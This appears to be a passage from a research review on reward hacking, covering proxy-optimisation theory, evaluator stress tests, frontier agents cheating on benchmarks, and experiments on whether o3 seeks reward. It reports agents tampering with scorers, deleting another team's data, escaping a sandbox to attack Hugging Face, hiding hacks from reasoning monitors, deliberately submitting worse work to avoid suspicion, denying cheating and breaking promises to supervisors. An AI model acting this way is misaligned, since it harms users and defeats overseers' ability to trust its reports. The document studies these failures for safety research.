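Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used environments small enough that they could calculate every score exactly, without a gold model. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff, branching trees and random environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and mixed the other into it in growing proportions to make ten proxies.

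Optimising the proxies harder made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This shows that the effect can occur without a language model or a learned reward. The 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often real training goes wrong, because it counts even tiny falls and developers don't choose rewards at random.

Their geometric explanation represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, the true reward rises until the policy reaches the first face, but may fall after that.

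Suppose an assistant has six hours to write notes, which take one hour each, and reports, which take two. Its owner wants only reports, but the proxy counts both.

| Notes | Reports | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

While there is time left, the assistant can write more reports and notes. Once it has filled the six hours, it can raise the count only by replacing each report with two notes. If a note were worth 0.4 of a report to the owner, the true reward would rise from 1.4 to 2.8 and then fall to 2.4. If a note were worth 0.6, the true reward would rise from 1.6 to 3.2 and then to 3.6. A small difference in how much the owner values a note can therefore determine whether the true reward falls at all.

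The geometry leads to a rule for *early stopping*, which means ending training before the true reward starts to fall. If developers know that the proxy's direction is within an angle θ of the true one, they should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × steepest possible gain per unit of distance.

In the example, the proxy rises at the steepest possible rate until all the time is used, then at 32% of that rate. Since 32% is roughly the sine of 18°, developers who think the proxy is off by at most 10° would continue, while those who allow for an error of 30° would stop at two notes and two reports.

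The rule prevents a fall in any true reward within θ of the proxy, so it often stops too early for the actual one. If a note is worth 0.6 of a report, stopping at the note gives up 0.4 of the report's value. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a reliable upper limit on θ, because the guarantee doesn't hold if the limit is too low.

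### Correlation under a reference policy

Almost every proxy in use is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a narrower definition based on a *reference policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the situations and actions the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. By this standard, the models in the 2022 study were hacking only once their gold score fell below zero, not as soon as it passed its peak.

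One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, a higher average speed goes with a shorter total commute. But a system that maximised average speed had its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars queued on the ramps waited indefinitely.

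Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with a correlation of r and gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

This guarantee is somewhat stronger than the one given earlier for correlated proxies. With a correlation of 0.9 and the best of 10 samples, the guaranteed true gain is 0.7 instead of 0.5. The stronger guarantee suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward in place of the usual KL penalty.

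A chi-squared penalty grows much faster than a KL penalty when a policy makes rare outputs more common. In the earlier example of a KL penalty failing, the policy made errors once in 1,000 outputs that the reference policy would make once in a trillion. Its KL divergence was only 0.02, but its chi-squared divergence was about a million.

They also recommend penalising changes in *occupancy*, which is how often the system ends up in each situation, as well as in how it acts there, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

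The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with each penalty at its best strength and the better of two ways of measuring occupancy.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −10.7 |
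| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 9.2 |

Without a penalty, all five systems ended up worse than their reference policies. For the pandemic and glucose tasks, most of the improvement came from penalising occupancy, and the choice between chi-squared and KL mattered less. For the chatbot, penalising occupancy is equivalent to penalising actions, and the advantage of chi-squared was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strengths, which developers without access to it couldn't do.

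### Stress tests for evaluators

Researchers can also use a gold score to test whether a warning system works. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) looks for gaming by altering outputs in controlled ways. If changing only the format of an answer raises its score, and other checks confirm that its meaning hasn't changed, the evaluator is rewarding something other than content.

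They compared the test's verdicts with human labels:

| | Language models | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | 1,200 | 2,156 |
| Precision (flagged cases that were gaming) | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| Recall (gaming that the test flagged) | 78.6% | 81.7% |
| Effect of acting on the warnings | Human win rate up 8.3 points | Hacking down 54.6% |

The language-model cases covered four tasks and two AI judges. The test gave warnings before quality declined, but about a quarter of its warnings were false and it missed about a fifth of the gaming.

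The reinforcement learning figures deserve less weight. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same precision, recall and reduction in hacking, but credits them to a different method with six detectors. Two of those detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which a panel of five experts had defined for each environment, so they can't work where nobody can score the true objective. The earlier paper also reports that mitigation reduced performance by 9.1%.

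### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) measured the true score as accuracy on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question with known answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a reward for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0%, no better than chance, to 7.2%.

The model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share of its responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% before training to 10.9% after. Accuracy was 65.7% among the roughly 35 responses that still had one, compared with 55.6% before training, but that is too few responses to tell whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

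The likely cause is that responses were cut off before they reached the answer. The instructions put the answer at the end, and the experiment limited responses to 256 tokens. The reward for length continued to about 308 words, which is more than fits, and responses grew until they hit the limit. A test with a higher limit would show whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer, but Sahoo and Shenk left that for future work. They suggest putting the answer first and ending the reward for length below the limit.

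This is a single training run with a deliberately bad reward. The reward's correlation with correctness stayed near zero, so it was hardly a proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The study is more informative about monitoring. A score designed to detect overly lawyerly writing depended almost entirely on length, so after training it was near its maximum for nearly every response and no longer distinguished good ones from bad. A check on whether case names looked plausible passed all 12 extracted names, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times.

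### Targets that nobody can score

When the gold score is a model, these experiments measure only part of the problem:

proxy = gold score + first error

gold score = target + second error.

These experiments show how optimisation affects the gap between the proxy and the gold score, but comparing the two can't reveal where the gold score itself is wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their riddle example, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 samples was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the correct answer, a sponge. In one of the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the outputs from a highly rated model began with the same line. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train their chatbot on the gold score for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could hack that score too.

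Developers can therefore learn more from failures in these experiments than from successes. A method that can't keep a model from drifting away from a gold score is unlikely to do so for a goal that is harder to measure. But a method may succeed only because the proxy and the gold model make similar errors, particularly when the two models come from the same family or learned from the same data.

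The formulas don't locate the peak for a new target either, because fitting α and β requires gold scores. Developers can get some gold scores by paying people to judge samples during training, and stop when the ratings fall. This works as long as people can recognise a better output. For a long proof or a large program that no reviewer fully understands, the ratings are another proxy and may not fall when true quality does.

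## Observations of frontier models and their benchmarks

In the experiments above, researchers usually chose a proxy they expected to fail. Companies that train frontier models choose rewards they hope will work, so the behaviour of those models is better evidence of how proxies fail in practice. It is also harder to interpret, because nobody has a true score to compare it with.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

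In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of its tests covers AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, somebody asks the agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. It freed the space without fooling a scorer, but it harmed the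 other team, much like the robot whose reward did not depend on the vase. Gray Swan's "reward hacking" therefore includes side effects and overreach as well as forged results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
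| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with openly available weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The scores are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models next to each other in the ranking may therefore differ only by chance, though chance can't explain the difference between 4% and 60%.

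All the models faced the same scenarios, so the differences in how often they cheated must come from the models. Some of the most capable models cheated least, even though a more capable system should find more loopholes, other things equal. Developers' training choices apparently matter more than capability, at least on tasks like these. Differences between models from the same company also suggest this, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. But the results don't show what the developers changed. They may have repaired the training tasks that rewarded cheating, trained against cheating directly, or produced models that recognise when they are being tested. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it less likely that a model has simply learned the right answers. The company pays for the public tests itself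 but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model with a low rate on 25 scenarios can still fail seriously elsewhere. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. The incident happened four months before GPT-6.2 was released, so it doesn't contradict that model's score, but a list of ordinary office and coding tasks could easily miss such behaviour. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view that cheating on small tasks is a warning about important ones. That seems reasonable, but good behaviour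 on small tasks is weaker evidence of good behaviour on important ones, which may offer opportunities to cheat that small tasks don't.

### Circumstances that change the rate

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a MIRI report on when reward hacking happens and what can mitigate it, traces the problem to imperfect proxies such as user ratings, benchmark scores and unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code). Imperfect proxies explain why models learn to cheat, but not why the same model's tendency to cheat depends so much on the situation.

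*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents that varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work. The agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, when the shared record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

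Most agents still copied the cheat when Vaid changed only its label from "accepted" to "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A team that runs many agents should probably delete a rejected cheat from the shared record, since other agents can still read how to do it if it is only labelled.

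Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. These tasks require an agent to break into a system and retrieve a "flag", a secret piece of text that proves it got in. Many agents found the flag without breaking in, by searching the internet for published solutions, reading the flag from the test infrastructure's files or probing the settings of their container (the isolated software environment they ran in).

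When not warned against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. Some models' scores were up to five times what they had earned. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which included a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure, which is harder to see.

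### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

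| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking, in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features associated with hacking, in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who tracked only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the 26% rise reflects the true growth in hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80. Hacking-related words declined much faster than openly discussed hacks, perhaps because the model began describing its shortcuts more briefly or in blander words.

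This is causal Goodhart. Taking a shortcut tends to produce a mention of the shortcut, which triggers the penalty, so training can avoid the penalty by removing either the shortcut or the mention. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut costs 0.5:

- honest attempt: 0.4
- shortcut with a mention: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- shortcut without a mention: 1

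Raising the penalty to 2 makes the open shortcut the worst choice, but the silent shortcut still earns 1. No penalty for mentioning the shortcut can make honesty the best choice while the silent shortcut earns full reward. The penalty might work on a task so hard that the model can't take the shortcut without writing it down, but that protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing.

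In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased the hacking itself, because ordinary training on a flawed reward could have raised hacking by 26% without any penalty. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised preserves such mentions as a warning sign.

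The sign may be less dependable in some models than in others. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

### A coding benchmark that stopped measuring ability

Benchmark scores are also proxies for a model's ability, and developers, customers and investors use them to compare models. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard benchmark for programming. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, which it must repair. It passes if hidden tests that failed before the repair now succeed and the tests of everything else still do.

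OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping the sound ones. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

The tests often reject correct repairs. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and required details that the description didn't mention. One test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails if it uses another name. In 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for features missing from the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change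 that repaired three faults.

The other reason is *contamination*, meaning that the models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem, and all three reproduced some original repairs or problem descriptions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

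The two faults push scores in opposite directions, and they interact. About 82 of the 500 problems have flawed tests, so a capable model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Near that limit, one of the few ways left to gain points is to remember what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter, remembered from the project's release notes, that the tests required but the description did not.

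This leak involves a Goodhart effect, even though it was probably accidental. Developers train on public code whether or not anybody uses it as a benchmark, but choosing the model with the highest score also favours the model that remembers most. This matters most at the top of the scale. OpenAI says that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. But it failed among the highest scores, as proxies often do.

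### Grading by what a maintainer would accept

Even when a model passes sound tests without cheating, the result can overstate what it has achieved. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects, who decide what goes into a project, to review changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The changes were written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this result as a limit on what the agents can do, because, unlike human programmers, they had no chance to respond to feedback.

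The software company Cognition built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 projects wrote, spending more than 40 hours on each. Every task has a list of criteria. Some are *blockers*, which a solution must meet for a maintainer to merge it, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The other criteria add to the score.

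Several of the checks address known weaknesses of test suites:

- A language model adapts the tests to the names that the agent chose, so a correct repair doesn't fail over a name like `get_annotation`.
- The agent must write tests of its own, and these must fail on the unrepaired code. A test that always passes earns nothing.
- The change must stay within set limits on which files it touches and how much it adds.
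- Before using a task, its author plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a bad solution, then writes an unusual but valid solution to see whether it fails.

One task asks for a new function through which the program should print every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical today, so the code would pass a test of the program's behaviour. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker. Claude Opus 4.8 nevertheless had the best results in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

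Lu and colleagues report that their benchmark produces 81% fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Their benchmark is a closer proxy for useful software, but its criteria reflect what one maintainer thought important when writing them, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Nobody checks whether the change causes problems a year later. Developers who trained models on such criteria could expect scores to keep rising after quality had peaked, as the medical model's checklist score did.

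Cognition doesn't plan to publish its benchmark's tasks, which protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. In Epoch AI's catalogue of benchmarks, the entry *SWE-bench Verified* has the label "Flawed", and *FrontierCode 1.1*, the entry on a later version of Cognition's benchmark, has the label "Not enough info".

### Research without a test suite

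When work has no test suite, people often judge it from a written report, which can make the work look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries to invent a better way to train models, achieves a small fraction of the gain from a known human method, and describes the result as a success. A reader who can measure both methods will notice the exaggeration, but a manager who has only the report will overrate the agent.

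AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that much of research is not like that. If so, people are using scores from tasks where a proxy is most trustworthy to predict performance on research where it is least trustworthy.

### Cheating that nobody detects

Estimates of how common cheating is depend heavily on how hard evaluators look for it. Kouremetis cites an audit by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs of a cybersecurity benchmark called Cybench, and another study that found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis's own figure is 37.1% of successful attempts, or about 15% of all attempts. The three figures aren't fully comparable, because the NIST figure is a share of all logs and the studies covered different models.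 But a gap this large suggests that the earlier audits missed a lot of cheating. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, now advises evaluators to search for cheating proactively.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

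Another approach is to plant loopholes whose use a program can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in command-line tasks, on the grounds that human inspection and AI judges are both unreliable. This removes most of the doubt about whether a model used a given loophole. However, it can't measure how often models find loopholes that nobody planted, and the measured rate of use depends on how tempting the planted ones are.

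Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into categories. Only 6.0% fall under reward hacking and 1.2% under test tampering, while 43.4% concern agents that did more than the user wanted. These shares probably understate reward hacking, because users soon notice a missing folder but rarely complain about a forged test result that looks like success.

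Observations of a model's behavior are weakest as evidence of its causes. An agent that edits a test may be repeating a habit that training rewarded, misreading what the user wants or pursuing the reward for its own sake, and the edited file looks the same in each case. Vaid's experiments come closest to identifying a cause because they changed one thing at a time, but they changed only the agent's surroundings. To find out what the model learned in training, researchers have to vary the training itself or what the model believes its grader wants.

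## Tests of whether models come to pursue the reward itself

Training selects behaviour that scores well, but that doesn't mean the trained model aims at the score. People often confuse the two claims because a model that aims at the score can behave identically throughout training to one that has only learned what tends to score well.

Suppose two coding assistants have both learned to pass tests by ending the process early with an exit status of zero. The first has learned only to exit early when a test looks hard, while the second predicts what will make the test program report success and does that. If the developers change the program so that an early exit counts as a failure, the first assistant will have no other way to game the tests. The second will look for one, and it may find a way that the developers haven't thought of.

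Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second assistant's tendency *reward-seeking*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses four cases to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking:

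| | No thought of reward | Acts on what it expects to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Solves a coding task without considering the score | Could write the expected answers into the code, but expects a grader to catch this and refrains |
| Reward hacking | The boat that circles to hit the same blocks | Writes in the expected answers because it concludes that this will score higher |

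The hardest kind of model for developers to recognise is one that avoids misconduct because it expects a grader to catch it. It passes tests of good behaviour but may behave differently when it expects no check. Training it against misconduct may only teach it which situations graders check.

A model may also pursue something other than the task or the reward. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive what the agents pursue in new settings. An agent that runs right because "right" was the most salient feature of its training would run past a coin on its left, which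 a reward-seeker would not do.

### Turner's argument and the replies

The AI safety researcher Alexander Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce models that aim at reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would rather receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and receive no reward.

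The argument starts from the fact that training strengthens the computations a network performed during an attempt that scored well. If an assistant reasons that the late fee depends on the number of days and gets the fee right, it becomes more likely to reason that way again. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the assistant has them and acts on them in attempts that score well. An agent that never tries to tamper with its reward gets no reinforcement for tampering, however large the resulting reward would be.

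On this view, a reward function is a tool for shaping a network, not a specification of which outcomes are good, and what the network learns may not resemble the reward function. Many of the proofs about imperfect proxies describe the policy with the highest possible proxy reward. If Turner is right, that policy can be a poor guide to what a trained model will do.

Some critics replied that the point was not new. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) had already distinguished the objective that training selects for from the objective that the trained model pursues. The dispute is partly about wording, since one can call reward the training algorithm's target without calling it the model's target.

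Others objected that some systems are built to aim at reward, such as one that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest. Some of the best game-playing programs search in roughly this way. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan ahead. Developers train most language models with such methods. But a language model that reasons at length before acting can plan in words, even though its training algorithm does not plan, so it is less clear whether the argument applies to it.

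A practical objection is that better rewards reinforce better habits even if the model never aims at the reward, and improving the reward is one of the few ways developers can influence what a model learns. Turner replied that nobody knows which rewards produce which habits of thought, so developers can't tell in advance whether a change to a reward function is an improvement.

The argument also depends on what the agent tries during training. A language model has trained on text about unit tests, graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so it may well reason about what the grader will check, whereas a network that learns a video game from scratch has no concept of a grader. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates. If a model sometimes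 reasons about its grader and those attempts score better, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen that reasoning. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest evidence is what models write in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But models don't always write down such reasoning. In tests of two *checkpoints* (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3, the model discussed its grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

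Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the difference between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

They therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training, in four steps:

1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. For example, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops.
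2. Have a language model expand the description into about 4,600 memos, articles and other documents for each authority. The documents describe only what each authority prefers, because a model might simply imitate a description of how AI models behave.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they write comprehensions.

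The method needs two opposed authorities because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favored comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership endorsed EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

With R as the share of solutions that use comprehensions, the measure is

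gap = logit R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops)

− logit R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions),

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit prevents the measure from flattening out near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to about 92%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. Both explanations are plausible, but they suggest that a single score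 is less trustworthy than a change between two versions of the same model.

### Results across o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that improved o3's capabilities and included no safety training. Testing three style preferences, six pairs of authorities and both directions of each preference required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint. The authorities included EU law as a control because it has little to do with a model's situation.

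Across 14 kinds of coding task, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so reinforcement learning hadn't simply made the model more responsive to any preference it read about. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

They also tested a preference with moral weight. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could only complete the coding task by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

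| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.75 to 4.2 logits. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

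Comparing the two columns with each other is more informative than comparing them with the original model. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because they discussed honesty so much.

The same checkpoint acted differently depending on what it had learned about the grader, even on a choice as arbitrary as single or double quotation marks, so a fixed trick can't explain these results. At a minimum, o3 had learned a general tendency to do what it has learned a grader rewards. The researchers considered several other explanations for the rise, including that later checkpoints just learned the documents better, and found that none accounted for it. They could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader.

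The test cannot distinguish between three possible reasons the model sides with the grader, because all three would produce the same gap. The model might treat approval as an end in itself, which would make the score its proxy terminal objective. It might want approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Or it might have a very broad habit of following whatever grading rules it remembers. For some purposes, the difference between such a habit and a motive hardly matters. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions the model believes will lead to some result, and makes no claim about a corresponding mechanism inside the model. A broad enough habit is a motivation by that definition.

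Training a model to cheat also increased its sensitivity to the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. When the documents swapped the grader's preference, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b changed how often it used comprehensions by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the figure rose only from 2 points to 15. On this test, Kimi K2.5 seems to have learned something much closer to a set of tricks than a general tendency to pursue what the grader rewards.

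*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The study was a course project, so it is modest evidence, but it suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The results may differ because OpenAI's training run was larger or more varied, or because o3 had more information about its own training. The o3 figures don't describe the released product, because the tested checkpoints lacked its safety training.

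### Knowledge of the gap before visible hacking

Contrastive tests require dozens of trained copies and detect a tendency only once it affects behaviour. Another approach is to look for what a model must know before it can hack. Researchers trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests and tracked three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and reasoning about how to exploit cases where the two differ. They measured these abilities by reading the models' reasoning, questioning the models directly, and looking for corresponding patterns in the networks' internal activity.

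The abilities developed in stages before sustained hacking began. The score from direct questioning predicted when hacking would start and how severe it would become, even while visible hacking was still rare. A developer could use this score as an early warning and fix the tests before training had rewarded many hacks.

A model can know about a loophole without wanting to use it. A model that wants only to write correct code also benefits from knowing what the tests accept, and a careful reviewer needs all three abilities. Two further results are closer to evidence of a motive. When the researchers changed the evaluator, the models' reasoning shifted to whichever gap between proxy and target still earned reward. When the researchers rewarded true correctness, open hacking declined but the underlying ability persisted. We would expect the shift from a model that aims at the score, but continued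 training on the new evaluator could also teach a model each exploit separately.

Removing the corresponding patterns from the networks' activity reduced hacking, which is good evidence that hacking depends on them. The result doesn't show whether the patterns are part of a model's motive for hacking or its ability to hack, because a model that can no longer tell what the tests accept will hack less whatever its goal is.

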